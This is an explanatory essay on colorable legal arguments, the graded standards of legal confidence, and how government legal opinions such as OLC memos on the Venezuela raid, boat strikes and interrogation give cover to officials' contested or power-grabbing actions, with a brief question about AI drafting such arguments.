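# AI Systems and Colorable Legal Justifications for Power Grabs

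## What is a colorable legal argument?

A colorable legal argument has enough support in law and fact not to be frivolous, whether or not it is likely to win. The term comes up mostly in procedural disputes, where judges use it to decide whether to hear a claim. It matters for government because officials often act on contested readings of their own powers. A written argument for the reading they prefer, which AI systems can now draft in minutes, can provide legal cover by persuading subordinates to carry out an order and protecting everyone involved afterwards. Officials have long sought such cover for power grabs, which are attempts to gain or keep public power by breaking or escaping the rules and checks meant to govern it.

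### Three answers about one order

In December 2025 the US government was preparing a military raid on Caracas to seize Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and bring him to the United States for prosecution. On December 23 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) advised that the President could lawfully order the raid. The office accepted that it would be an armed conflict under international law, but concluded that it would not be "war in the constitutional sense," so the President would not have to consult Congress.

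Suppose an official asks three lawyers whether this order is legal. The first says there is an argument for it, because the OLC approved the use of force in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018 without congressional authorization, on the ground that the action served important national interests and its expected nature, scope and duration fell short of war. The second says the argument is reasonable. This is a stronger claim, because the lawyer must have considered the counterarguments, including that a special forces raid on a foreign capital may be too different from those operations for the earlier opinions to apply. The third says the argument is the best view of the law, meaning that an impartial lawyer who weighed the arguments on all sides would think it the most likely to be correct.

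All three may be speaking honestly, and an official in a hurry may hear the same "yes" from each, but saying that an argument exists is different from saying that it is reasonable or that it is right. Dan Maurer, a law professor and retired Army lawyer, disputed the claim of reasonableness in *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'* (Maurer, 2026). Maurer used "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without regard for whether it is true. Maurer objected that, on the President's constitutional authority, the OLC relied on two of its own earlier opinions and discussed neither the Constitution's text nor any court decision. Maurer did not contend that the conclusion was necessarily wrong.

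### What courts mean by "colorable" and "frivolous"

Courts require little for a claim to be colorable. In a Social Security case (available on FindLaw), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated a claim as colorable if it is not "wholly insubstantial, immaterial, or frivolous." The claimant, Rolen, had complained of losing benefits without due process and cited arguably relevant case law, which was enough to get the claim heard in court.

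In the Second Circuit, a claim is colorable if it has "some legal and factual support," considered in light of the claimant's reasonable beliefs. The test comes from a 1980 case, *Nemeroff v. Abelson*. Using it in *Park Ave. Bank, N.A. v. Ziraat Bankasi*, the court upheld a finding that one party's claim was entirely without color because the party never had any evidence for it. A bankruptcy court applied the same test in *Melting Moments, Inc. v. Helmsley Hotels, Inc.* when it refused to make a losing plaintiff pay the other side's costs, since a person with a colorable claim has not sued in bad faith. The Third Circuit has said that a colorable claim need not succeed, but a party may not "dress up a claim with legal clothing" to get a hearing. The immigrant in that case had invoked due process but mostly complained about how an immigration judge had weighed the evidence.

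Judges in these cases used the word "colorable" to decide whether to hear a party or make it pay, not to decide who was right. An official who calls an order lawful because a colorable argument supports it is therefore making a mistake, since a court could hear that argument and still reject it.

A legal argument that falls short of colorable is frivolous. Almost every US jurisdiction has a rule patterned on Rule 3.1 of the American Bar Association's (ABA) model rules of conduct. That rule, quoted in the ABA's *The Ethical Prohibition Against Pursuing Frivolous Claims and Lawyers' Duty to Investigate* (2016), forbids lawyers to bring or contest a case without a nonfrivolous basis in law and fact. Such a basis includes "a good faith argument for an extension, modification, or reversal of existing law." Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets a similar standard. A lawyer who files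 a paper in federal court certifies that its legal contentions rest on existing law, or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law or making new law, and that its factual contentions have evidence behind them or probably will. According to the ABA's *Other Liability Concerns Arising from the Pursuit of Frivolous Claims* (2016), lawyers accused of frivolous filings face motions for sanctions under rules like Rule 11 more often than professional discipline.

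Whether an argument is frivolous generally depends on what a reasonable attorney would think of it, so a lawyer cannot plead ignorance of settled law. But *Saber-rattling*, another ABA book chapter, points out that an argument can be meritless without being frivolous. No clear rule separates a weak argument from one weak enough to justify punishing the lawyer who makes it.

Lawyers have wide latitude to argue for changes in the law. Lexplug's *Hunter v. Earthgrains Co. Bakery* summarizes a case in which a trial judge sanctioned a lawyer for taking a position contrary to her own circuit's binding precedent. The appeals court held that the sanction was an abuse of discretion. Most other circuits agreed with her position, and the Supreme Court later substantially adopted it. Law could hardly develop if lawyers could argue only what judges had already accepted. Still, she was making her argument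 to a court, and it could not help her client until judges agreed with it.

### The ladder, with rough numbers

Several grades of confidence lie between a frivolous argument and a clearly lawful act. In ascending order, they are colorable, reasonable, and more likely right than not. Constitutional lawyers seldom put numbers on these grades, but tax lawyers do, because the penalty for a wrong tax return depends on how strong the taxpayer's position was. Ventry and Borden, in *Probability, Professionalism, and Protecting Taxpayers*, describe how, over three decades, the Treasury, Congress and the ABA came to require tax lawyers to estimate a position's chances with numerical precision.

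The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Study of Present-Law Penalty and Interest Provisions* (1999), prepared by congressional tax staff, includes a table of figures for the standards then in force. Rothman's *Tax Opinion Practice* (2011) offers the average figures that experienced tax lawyers would probably give if forced to.

| Standard | Joint Committee on Taxation | Rothman | Where the number comes from |
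|---|---|---|---|
| Not frivolous | 5–10% | no figure | Convention |
| Reasonable basis | 20% | 20–30% | Convention |
| Realistic possibility of success | 33⅓% | 33⅓% | Treasury regulation, no longer in effect |
| Substantial authority | 40% | 35–40% | Convention |
| More likely than not | over 50% | over 50% | Treasury regulation |
| "Should" | not listed | 70–75% | Convention |
| "Will" | not listed | 90–95% or more | Convention |

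The congressional staff attributed only the one-third figure to Treasury regulations and the rest to a general consensus of scholars and practitioners. The regulation in force in August 2026, the eCFR's *Substantial understatement of income tax*, also defines "more likely than not" as a greater than 50 percent likelihood. It places "substantial authority" between that standard and "reasonable basis" but doesn't give it a number. Tax lawyers developed the terms "should" and "will" themselves, without a basis in statute. A "will" opinion is the closest tax practice comes to "clearly lawful" because, in Rothman's view, the lawyer who gives one sees no material risk of being wrong.

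Rothman acknowledges that practitioners do not all agree on exactly what the conventional terms imply. According to Wood LLP's *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion*, most opinions range from "reasonable basis" to "should," with "not frivolous" below that range and "will" above it. The Treasury declined to rank the standards formally when commentators asked where reasonable basis falls among them (Federal Register, 1998).

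The Treasury has been clearer about the weakest arguments. Under its definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), reasonable basis is "significantly higher than not frivolous," and a position that is "merely a colorable claim" does not meet it. A merely colorable argument therefore ranks just above a frivolous one. Nobody assigns that level a probability, but on the congressional staff's figures its chance of success would be between one in twenty and one in five. Under current rules, which The Tax Adviser set out in August 2026, a practitioner may not willfully, recklessly or through gross incompetence advise a client to take a return position that lacks a reasonable basis, so an argument that is good enough to file in court can still be too weak for a tax return.

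Even the middle rungs are compatible with being probably wrong. The congressional staff objected that the standards of 1999 arguably legitimized positions with at least a 67 percent chance of being unlawful, with no duty to tell the tax authorities. Doran (2013) made a similar complaint about the one-in-five standard and argued that taxpayers should report only positions they reasonably and in good faith believe to be correct. Substantial authority can also exist for two opposite treatments of the same item, because the test asks only whether the support is substantial in relation to the authority against it. (Legal theorists argue over how often the accepted materials of law fail to settle on one answer.)

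The best view can fall short of "more likely than not." Rothman imagines a transaction that a court might characterize in three ways, with chances of 30, 30 and 40 percent. The third is the best view, but it is still more likely wrong than right. Rothman also leans toward thinking that some two-sided questions are too close to call, though other practitioners insist that a lawyer can always say which side is stronger.

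These figures apply only roughly to disputes over executive power. Tax lawyers work with a dense body of rulings, while courts have decided comparatively little about when a president may use force unilaterally. Rothman doubts that probability means much even in tax, since nobody can run the same case many times. Each percentage is the chance of winning *if someone challenges the position*, and the tax regulation forbids counting the chance that nobody will audit the return. That reasoning carries over well to executive power, since an order does not become more lawful because no court is likely to hear a case about it.

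### Advocate and adviser

An advocate argues for a client's position, while an adviser tells the client candidly what the law is. The "not frivolous" standard was written for advocates. Missouri, whose rule has the same wording as Model Rule 3.1, puts it under the heading "Advocate," and the comment in the Missouri Supreme Court's *Meritorious Claims and Contentions* (1993) opens with the duty to use legal procedure "for the fullest benefit of the client's cause."

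The bar for a colorable argument can be low in litigation because the other side answers, the rules force both parties to disclose facts and legal authority, and a judge with no stake in the outcome decides. When opponents of stricter standards for tax returns compared filing a return to litigation, the Joint Committee on Taxation staff responded that the authorities presume a return correct and seldom challenge it, and that no independent arbiter hears both sides. The staff concluded that people filing returns should meet a higher standard of accuracy than people filing lawsuits.

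Legal advice inside government is more like a tax return than a lawsuit. The Office of Legal Counsel says it advises the President and all executive agencies under authority delegated by the Attorney General. It writes opinions on particularly difficult questions and on disputes between agencies, and it reviews every proposed executive order for form and legality. Officials across the executive branch treat its opinions as binding unless the office, the Attorney General or the President overrides them. The office's stated principles commit it to the adviser's role, but Maurer notes that in national security matters the facts are often classified and the decisions often escape judicial review. The Venezuela raid was over in hours, and the public first saw the opinion, heavily redacted, ten days after the raid began.

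An adviser can be candid without vetoing every doubtful position. The congressional staff would have let taxpayers take positions with a less than even chance of success, since some turn out to be correct, if they had substantial authority and disclosed the position. A government lawyer can likewise tell an official that an argument is respectable but will probably lose. The problem arises when the lawyer says only that an argument exists and the official repeats this as a finding that the act is legal.

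The staff had found something similar in tax practice. In 1999, the law held professional preparers to a lower standard than their clients, and courts excused clients who had reasonably relied on a preparer's advice. Both could therefore sometimes avoid a penalty, even for a position with no reasonable basis. An official who relies on a government lawyer's opinion can gain similar protection.

### Power grabs that look lawful

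An act can look legal and still be a power grab. For example, a president who expects to lose an election might postpone it, citing a statute that permits "necessary measures" in an emergency. A lawyer could argue, perhaps not frivolously, that those words cover elections. If the best reading is that they don't, the president has broken the rules, but stays in office while the courts decide and commands many of the people who would have to enforce their ruling. Or an official might have real authority to dismiss an inspector, reassign an investigation and cut an agency's staff, and combine these steps so that nobody is left who can check the official's power.

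A contested action is an official act whose legality competent lawyers dispute and no final authority has settled. Governments take such actions routinely, and some prove lawful, so not every contested action is a power grab. Lawyers dispute the legality of the Venezuela order, in part because they disagree about whether it bypassed a check that the Constitution gives to Congress.

AI raises two questions about colorable legal arguments. The first is whether it makes them easier to obtain. Until now, an official who wanted a legal memorandum needed a lawyer willing to write it, and lawyers take time, cost money and sometimes refuse. The second is how an AI system should judge legality when officials ask it to help carry out a contested order as well as defend it. It could treat the order as legal if any argument for it exists, only if the argument is reasonable, or only if the argument is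 right, and somebody has to decide which.

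## Why can lawyers so often argue both sides of a question about executive power?

Colorable arguments are easy to find because constitutions, statutes, past decisions and the accepted methods of reading them often support more than one answer. Legal theorists call this indeterminacy, and they have long argued about how much of the law is indeterminate. If all of it were, a lawyer could never truthfully tell an official that an order was illegal.

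### Theories of indeterminacy

The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that ordinary language is one source of legal indeterminacy. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains Hart's view that a rule has a core of clear cases surrounded by a penumbra of doubtful ones. Hart later called this feature of general words "open texture." Careful drafting can shrink the penumbra but not remove it, because no drafter can foresee every case. Hart thought that judges in penumbral cases have to make a choice that the rule does not settle.

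The Harvard law professor Lon Fuller thought that even the core was less secure than this. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked whether the rule would forbid local patriots from mounting a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, yet few people would be sure that the rule forbids it until they had asked what the rule is for. Lawyers can therefore create doubt either by disputing what a vague word covers or by arguing that applying a clear word literally would not serve the rule's purpose.

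The accepted methods of reading statutes also conflict. The American scholar Karl Llewellyn showed this in *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons* (1950) by listing the canons of construction, the maxims courts cite when they interpret statutes, in two columns headed "thrust" and "parry." Under one canon, "A statute cannot go beyond its text." The canon opposite allows courts to go beyond the text to achieve the statute's purpose. In another pair, one canon bars interpretation when a statute's design is clearly stated, while the other allows courts to look behind the stated purpose for the real one.

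A lawyer could apply either pair of canons to the imaginary emergency statute that permits "necessary measures." To stop a president from postponing an election, the lawyer would argue that the statute does not mention elections and cannot reach beyond its text. To help the president, the lawyer would argue that the statute exists to get the country through emergencies and that courts should read it as broadly as that purpose requires. Judges have used all four canons, so either argument would look normal in a brief.

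Llewellyn found the same freedom in the use of precedent. In one day's opinions from a good state court, he counted 26 different ways of handling earlier cases, all of them correct, and concluded that a disputed question of law may have "two, three, or ten" correct answers. But he did not think judges could do as they liked. He thought that to persuade a court, a lawyer who cites a canon must also show that the proposed reading makes good sense of the situation and that the words can support it. *Llewellyn’s “Dueling Canons”* (2006) reexamined the cases he had cited, found that some gave the canons only partial support, and proposed ways to resolve the real conflicts.

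The critical legal studies movement, a group of left-wing American scholars active from the 1970s, made the most radical claim, which in its strongest form was that legal reasoning never dictates a result and that politics decides instead. Duncan Kennedy argued that legal doctrine contains commitments to both self-reliance and solidarity, and to both firm rules and flexible standards, so a judge can find respectable support for either side of a dispute. Mark Tushnet argued that a skilled lawyer can make almost any result consistent with the precedents. *Indeterminacy and Good Faith* points out that Tushnet's work on advocacy also bears on how indeterminacy develops over time. If enough advocates work on a settled question, it can be open again in twenty years.

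Ronald Dworkin, who succeeded Hart at Oxford, took the opposite position. He held that law includes principles as well as rules, and that even a hard case nearly always has a right answer, which follows from the interpretation that best fits and justifies the legal record as a whole. His favorite example was an 1889 New York case in which a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit because nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin accepted that good lawyers might never agree on the right answer, but he thought there could still be one and some of them could be mistaken about it.

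In *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* (1987), the legal theorist Lawrence Solum calls the law determinate in a case if the legal materials allow only one of the imaginable results, indeterminate if they allow all of them, and underdeterminate if they allow more than one but not all. Kennedy and Tushnet gave good reasons to think that law is often underdeterminate. Those reasons do not show that it is indeterminate, because a lawyer who can defend two answers may still be unable to defend a third. In *Politics and Legal Arguments Can Coexist* (2026), the law professor Paul Gowder gives the example of electing a 19-year-old president, which the law rules out whatever a lawyer's politics.

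### Why disputed cases mislead

The law is more settled than well-known cases can make it seem. Lawyers on both sides of those cases usually sound plausible because people rarely pay lawyers to fight over questions with obvious answers. Suppose that 10,000 legal questions arise in a year, and 200 of them are unclear. If half of the unclear questions go to court but only one in a hundred of the clear ones do, judges will see 100 unclear cases and 98 clear ones. Anyone who studied only those cases would think that about half of all legal questions were unclear, when the true share was 2 percent.

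According to teaching notes from Pomona College, Hart thought the American legal realists exaggerated how much judges choose. He reasoned that doubt about some applications of a law does not make the law doubtful in general, and that most laws are clear enough to follow without difficulty. Even Llewellyn, a leading realist, estimated that in about six out of ten appeals the judges see the sense of the case so clearly that lining up the authorities is nearly automatic. Appeals are also a skewed sample, because they are the cases that the parties thought worth contesting a second time. Law students meet the same sample in their casebooks. *Nine Takes on Indeterminacy, With Special Emphasis on the Criminal Law* describes how, after students have learned to argue both sides of every case, the suspicion that law has no answers seems inevitable.

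Legal opinions written inside government also come from a skewed sample of questions. The OLC gets difficult questions, not settled ones such as whether a president's term ends after four years, so legally doubtful acts make up a far larger share of its published opinions than of a president's day-to-day acts.

### Why executive power is unusually open

Even allowing for this selection, the law of executive power leaves more room for argument than most law. The constitutional text is short. Article I lists the powers of Congress one by one, from taxing to declaring war. Article II vests "the executive Power" in a president but never defines it, and adds only a few specific powers and duties, such as commanding the armed forces and granting pardons.

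Courts have filled in little of the detail. In a 1952 opinion on President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Franklin Roosevelt's Attorney General, complained that there was surprisingly little useful authority on concrete questions of presidential power. A century and a half of debate had produced apt quotations for each side of any question, and he thought they "largely cancel each other."

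Precedents are scarce partly because many disputes over executive power are not justiciable, meaning that courts cannot decide them. A person who sues in federal court must have suffered a particular injury, and judges leave some questions to the elected branches. When President Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan without the Senate's consent, members of Congress sued. In 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether he had that power, so lawyers can still argue either side.

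What presidents do can become legal authority. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in the steel case that a long, unbroken executive practice, which Congress knew of and never questioned, may help to define "executive Power." This is reasonable, because a working arrangement between two branches of government is evidence of what both took the Constitution to mean. But it favors the branch that acts first. A president can act alone in an afternoon, while Congress has to assemble majorities to object, and lawyers may later describe its silence as consent. The OLC's Caracas opinion relied on the precedents of Libya and Syria, and future opinions can cite Caracas as well.

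### One clause, two arguments

Article II also requires that the president "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed." Suppose Congress has appropriated money for a program, but the president thinks it is wasteful and wants to leave the money unspent. This is called impoundment, and lawyers still dispute whether it is legal. Prakash and Sunstein (2025), writing about radical constitutional change, mention the effort to revive "a long-dormant Impoundment Power."

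A lawyer for the president could argue as follows. The clause gives the job of executing the laws to the president alone. Taking care involves judgment about how to do the job. "The Laws" are plural, so the president must execute all of them together, including laws against waste and limits on borrowing, and must sometimes hold back on one to honor another. To execute a law "faithfully" is to serve its purpose, and spending money after that purpose has lapsed does not serve it. The lawyer could also cite Thomas Jefferson, who told Congress in 1803 that he had not spent $50,000 it had provided for gunboats, because events on the Mississippi had made them unnecessary for the time being. The lawyer would conclude that an appropriation limits what the president may spend but does not require the president to spend it.

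The lawyer on the other side starts from the same words. The president "shall" take care, so the clause imposes a duty. "Faithfully" restricts how the president may perform that duty, and it would be an odd word for a power to set a law aside. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 had condemned the Crown's practice of suspending laws, and the Constitution's drafters knew this. A president who dislikes a spending bill can already veto it, and Congress can override the veto by a two-thirds vote of each house. A power to refuse to spend would be a second veto that Congress could not override. The Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in 1838, after a Postmaster General refused to pay contractors the full sum Congress had ordered. The Court held that a duty to see the laws executed does not imply a power to forbid their execution. Congress had authorized Jefferson to build *up to* fifteen gunboats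 with a sum *not exceeding* $50,000, so the statute left the choice to him.

Both arguments are colorable, but the second is stronger, and a lawyer can see why without knowing the president's party. The second accounts for every word of the clause, while the first gives little weight to "shall." The second also explains the gunboat episode, the best evidence for the first, because the episode makes sense if presidents have only the discretion that Congress gives them. The second fits the rest of the Constitution, while the first would make the override rule pointless. The first has also failed to persuade lawyers who had good reason to favor it. William Rehnquist, who ran the OLC under President Nixon and later became Chief Justice, advised in 1969 that neither reason nor precedent supported a broad constitutional power to refuse to spend.

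The president's lawyer would do better with the narrower claim that this particular statute sets a maximum and leaves the amount to the president. That claim might well be right for some programs, and it would give the president much less power.

### From "off the wall" to "on the wall"

Lawyers' sense of which arguments are respectable can change quickly. The constitutional scholar Jack Balkin explained how in a 2012 article in *The Atlantic*, which Blackman (2012) quoted at length in *Balkin*. An argument is "off the wall" if most well-trained lawyers think it clearly wrong, and "on the wall" if they think it at least plausible. Once an argument is on the wall, it may become law, especially before sympathetic judges.

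Endorsement by people with credentials helps a legal argument gain acceptance. In *Radical Constitutional Change*, which the National Constitution Center's *Moving Trump’s birthright citizenship order from off the wall* discusses, Prakash and Sunstein call elites the gatekeepers of every such change. But Balkin did not think professors could make an argument acceptable by themselves. They make off-the-wall arguments all the time, and are often rewarded for it, but most of those arguments stay off the wall. Balkin thought support from a major political party and the institutions around it mattered most.

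Balkin's main example was the challenge to the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health care law, which required most Americans to have health insurance. The challengers argued that Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce did not let it order people to buy something. Many lawyers and law professors thought this argument was crazy. Within three years five Supreme Court justices had accepted it, although the Court upheld the requirement under Congress's taxing power.

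The episode fits Balkin's account well. The Republican Party backed the challenge, and Highsmith (2020) uses the health care cases to show what parties can do that private litigants cannot, such as supplying the machinery for public litigation and showing courts how much a challenge matters. But the quality of the lawyering may have counted too. Blackman, a law professor, complained that Balkin ignored how badly the administration had defended what should have been an easy case. In a later essay, Blackman described a concerted campaign to draw attention to the law's unpopularity and a legal strategy that attacked only the insurance requirement, so that judges could accept the argument without disturbing the precedents since the New Deal.

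An argument can get "on the wall" without anything having gone wrong. Prakash and Sunstein point out that in 1930 it would have been outlandish to suggest that the Constitution forbids racial segregation. Balkin's account explains when lawyers start to take an argument seriously, not whether the argument is correct.

### The birthright citizenship dispute

The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, grants citizenship to everyone born in the United States "and subject to the jurisdiction thereof." In 1985 two Yale professors, Peter Schuck and Rogers Smith, argued that this phrase left Congress free to decide whether the children of unauthorized immigrants are citizens. *Birthright Citizenship and the Politics of Constitutional Law (Part II)* (Drall and Moyn, 2026) traces the idea's later history. Congress rejected it, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel dismissed it. John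 Eastman, who later led the legal effort to overturn the 2020 election, spent years promoting a version of it with little success. When Donald Trump floated an executive order to restrict birthright citizenship during his first term, two prominent scholars, Akhil Amar and Steven Calabresi, wrote that it would be "unanimously laughed out of court."

Trump issued the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. It denied citizenship to a child whose mother was in the country unlawfully or temporarily, unless the father was a citizen or a lawful permanent resident. A federal judge in Seattle called the government's position "blatantly unconstitutional." Then the law professors Randy Barnett and Ilan Wurman published a *New York Times* essay titled "Trump Might Have a Case on Birthright Citizenship." A blog post from that week, *Who Is Good Enough to Be Treated with Respect?*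 (2025), noted that such an essay had taken 26 days to appear and suggested that the delay showed how hard the case was to make. More scholarship followed, and 24 Republican state attorneys general urged the Supreme Court to hear the dispute. A year after the Seattle judge's remark, another federal judge wrote that the debate had taken on "a more measured tone."

Schuck and Smith had excellent credentials in 1985, but the idea won little support for three decades. The Constitution's text did not change in that time, and the arguments changed less than one might expect. Drall and Moyn cite a 1986 review that found Schuck and Smith had largely repeated the dissenters in *United States v. Wong Kim Ark*, the Supreme Court's 1898 decision on the same clause. The difference by 2025 was that a president and most of his party wanted the argument to succeed.

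In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Barbara*, decided on June 30, 2026, Chief Justice John Roberts and four other justices held that the children covered by the order are citizens at birth. The government's side had argued that being "subject to the jurisdiction" of the United States requires a kind of allegiance that comes only from parents who are domiciled there, meaning that the country is their permanent home. The majority read the phrase to mean subject to the country's power to govern, which covers nearly everyone on its soil, with narrow exceptions such as the children of foreign diplomats. English and early American law had followed the same rule, even for a child whose mother was only passing through. The word "domicile" hardly appears in the relevant congressional debates, and the clause does not mention parents.

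Six justices voted against the birthright citizenship order, five of them because they found it unconstitutional. The sixth, Justice Brett Kavanaugh, thought it violated a federal citizenship statute but not the Constitution (Coyle, 2026, *In birthright citizenship opinions, a major constitutional disagreement*). Justices Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch dissented. Thomas argued that the framers of the Fourteenth Amendment meant it for people in the United States who "called it home," such as freed slaves, and that text, early practice and precedent all supported a domicile requirement.

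Kavanaugh's vote depended on a question of executive power that the constitutional debate had largely hidden. Congress had also put the citizenship rule in a statute, which a president cannot change by order. The post *Birthright Citizenship* (2026) had pointed this out months earlier. The government answered that Congress, in passing the statute, meant to adopt whatever the constitutional clause truly meant. If five justices had accepted both that answer and Thomas's reading, the order would have stood. Just Security (2026) reported that a Republican congressman introduced a bill on July 9 to write the order's exclusions into the statute, so the argument is still taken seriously.

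Before the ruling, Drall and Moyn had predicted that the order might well lose, and that if it did, it would be because conservatives disagreed with each other, not because of the quality of anyone's legal work. They argued that challengers of a settled rule "just need the argument to be plausible," and that scholars who answer it on its own terms help make it plausible. Gowder, who had written against the order, replied that the argument was already circulating, and that if nobody answered it, a willing court could declare the question settled the other way. Gowder also thought that the argument's weakness was the best evidence of its political motive, and showing that weakness requires engaging with the argument.

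The result does not settle their disagreement. Two of the five justices in the majority, Roberts and Amy Coney Barrett, are conservatives appointed by Republican presidents. They may have found the government's history unconvincing, or they may have had other reasons to resist this president on this issue. But Gowder seems right on the narrower point that some arguments can be better than others even if politics influences which ones judges accept. Even Drall and Moyn allow that the order's opponents may have been correct about the law.

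### How much a colorable argument proves

If lawyers can find a colorable argument for most contested orders, lawful or not, then finding one for a particular order is only weak evidence that it is lawful. Suppose they can find one for practically every lawful order and for four out of five unlawful ones. Someone who gave an order a 50 percent chance of being lawful would raise that to about 56 percent on learning that a colorable argument exists. The numbers are invented, but the evidence is weak whenever such arguments are common for both lawful and unlawful orders. Failure to find one would be much stronger evidence that an order is unlawful, since a lawful order almost always has at least a respectable argument behind it.

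A better guide is how well the argument withstands the best reply to it. The case for impoundment stops looking respectable once one reads the gunboat statute. The domicile argument persuaded serious scholars and three justices, and a fourth accepted enough of it to think the order's exclusions constitutional. But it could not explain why a clause supposedly about parents' permanent homes doesn't mention parents or homes.

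## What does a legal opinion do for an official who wants to act?

A legal opinion can be very useful to an official even if it is wrong. It reassures and protects subordinates and gives allies something to cite, often before critics can read it. Government lawyers can also use it as precedent for the next opinion.

A recent OLC opinion has served most of these purposes. On September 2, 2025, the US military began attacking boats in the Caribbean, and later in the eastern Pacific, whose crews it suspected of smuggling drugs. A critic quoted by Common Dreams put the death toll at more than 210 by June 2026. The OLC had approved the campaign in a classified opinion. According to officials who spoke to The Intercept (2025), the office reasoned that the drugs are lawful military targets because they fund cartels that are in an armed conflict with the United States. *Memo Blessing Boat Strikes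 Relies on Trump's Claims* (Goddard, 2025) cites a *New York Times* report that the opinion runs to more than 40 pages and takes its premise of an armed conflict largely from the White House's own assertions.

### Reassuring and protecting subordinates

Military officers must obey lawful orders and refuse patently illegal ones, such as an order to murder a civilian. Officers who doubt an order risk punishment whether they obey or refuse. An opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) removes most of that risk, because officials across the executive branch treat the office's view of the law as binding. The Intercept reported that senior military and civilian lawyers had questioned the boat strikes before they began. Once the OLC approved the strikes, anyone who still objected had to argue that the Justice Department was wrong.

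The opinion also protects people from later prosecution. John Rizzo, a former general counsel of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), called this kind of advice a "golden shield." *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield* explains how it works. It appeared in *Executive Functions*, a newsletter by Jack Goldsmith, who once ran the OLC, and Bob Bauer, a White House counsel under President Obama. Under a doctrine called entrapment by estoppel, the government violates due process if it prosecutes someone who reasonably relied on its own authorized advice that an act was legal. A new administration also has a practical reason not to prosecute. If it charged people who had relied on an earlier OLC opinion, officials would stop trusting its own lawyers' opinions.

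The doctrine requires reasonable reliance on the advice, but the advice does not have to be correct. A colorable argument that would lose in court may therefore still protect the people who act on it. It might even protect a president. In 2024 a lawyer for the special counsel prosecuting Donald Trump told the Supreme Court that charging a president who had followed the Attorney General's advice would raise a due process problem.

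A legal opinion might not protect an official who conspired with the lawyer to produce it, although the special counsel's lawyer doubted that this would come up in practice. Executive Functions also suggested that a future administration might be less willing to respect legal opinions from Trump's second term. But it predicted that convictions would still be difficult and that Trump would issue large numbers of pardons before leaving office.

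### Winning the argument before it starts

Officials can cite an opinion without defending its reasoning, even when nobody else has seen it. When the Pentagon gave Congress its legal case for the boat strikes in 2025, it relied heavily on the OLC's opinion, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. Lawmakers had asked for the opinion but not received it. They were allowed to read it in mid-November, more than two months after the first strike. One senator found it "broad enough to authorize just about anything," according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*.

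The ACLU, a civil liberties group, sued to make the opinion public. It argued that the government had adopted the opinion as its working law and so could not keep it secret. In a letter to the court, the ACLU (2026) cited testimony by Todd Blanche, then the nominee for Attorney General, that the OLC's analysis was the legal basis for the strikes. The government replied that the opinion was classified and privileged, and that releasing it would expose intelligence sources. The judge, Paul Engelmayer, asked whether the same claim of privilege would cover every OLC memo. According to the ACLU, his ruling on September 30, 2026 rejected most of the government's reasons for secrecy. The government asked him to reconsider, and the two sides were still arguing over the opinion in November.

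Even a short delay can help the official. On March 24, 2019, Attorney General William Barr told Congress that the evidence in Special Counsel Robert Mueller's report did not establish that President Trump had obstructed justice. An OLC memo of the same date supported this conclusion. The public could not read Mueller's report until April 18, so for 25 days people had little to discuss except Barr's account. A federal judge later found that Justice Department lawyers had written the memo at the same time as the letter to Congress, after Barr had decided not to bring charges.

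### The interrogation memos

The best-known example of legal cover is a pair of memos the OLC issued on August 1, 2002. The CIA wanted to use harsh methods on Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner it believed to be a senior member of al-Qaeda. A federal statute makes it a crime to commit torture abroad, and defines torture as an act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering." John Yoo, a deputy at the OLC, did most of the drafting, and Jay Bybee, its head, signed both memos. One, to the White House, interpreted the statute. The other, to Rizzo at the CIA, approved ten techniques, including waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning.

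In their memo to the White House, Yoo and Bybee interpreted the statute narrowly. They argued that physical pain is "severe" only if it is as intense as the pain of organ failure, the loss of a bodily function or death. They took this test from statutes on health benefits, which mention severe pain as one sign of a medical emergency and were not written to define it. They argued that mental harm counts only if it lasts for months or years. They also read "specifically intended" to mean that an interrogator who knew he would cause severe pain might still be innocent if causing it was not his objective.

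In case those readings failed, Yoo and Bybee also argued that an interrogator charged with torture could plead necessity or self-defense, on the ground that he was preventing a terrorist attack. They further argued that the statute would be unconstitutional if it interfered with interrogations the President had ordered as commander in chief. They reached that conclusion without discussing the 1952 steel seizure case, the leading decision on a president's power to do what Congress has forbidden.

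Goldsmith took over the OLC in October 2003 and concluded that the reasoning was badly flawed. He withdrew the memo to the White House in June 2004, shortly after it leaked to the press. He submitted his resignation at the same time, so that the White House could not reverse the decision without appearing to have forced him out. But he did not withdraw the memo that approved the techniques. That December the OLC issued a replacement that dropped the comparison with organ failure, but said in a footnote that the office's earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would be the same under the new standard. In 2005 the OLC approved the techniques again. Goldsmith's withdrawal therefore changed the government's stated reasons more than it changed what the CIA could do.

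The Justice Department's ethics office spent about five years investigating Yoo and Bybee. In 2009 it found that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct and that Bybee had acted "in reckless disregard" of his duty to give thorough, objective and candid advice. It planned to refer both men to their state bars for possible discipline. David Margolis, a senior career official, overruled the office in January 2010. He thought the memos were seriously flawed and both men had shown poor judgment. But he found that the office had not identified a clear standard that they had knowingly or recklessly broken, and he believed Yoo sincerely held his extreme views of presidential power. By then Yoo was a law professor and Bybee was a federal appeals judge.

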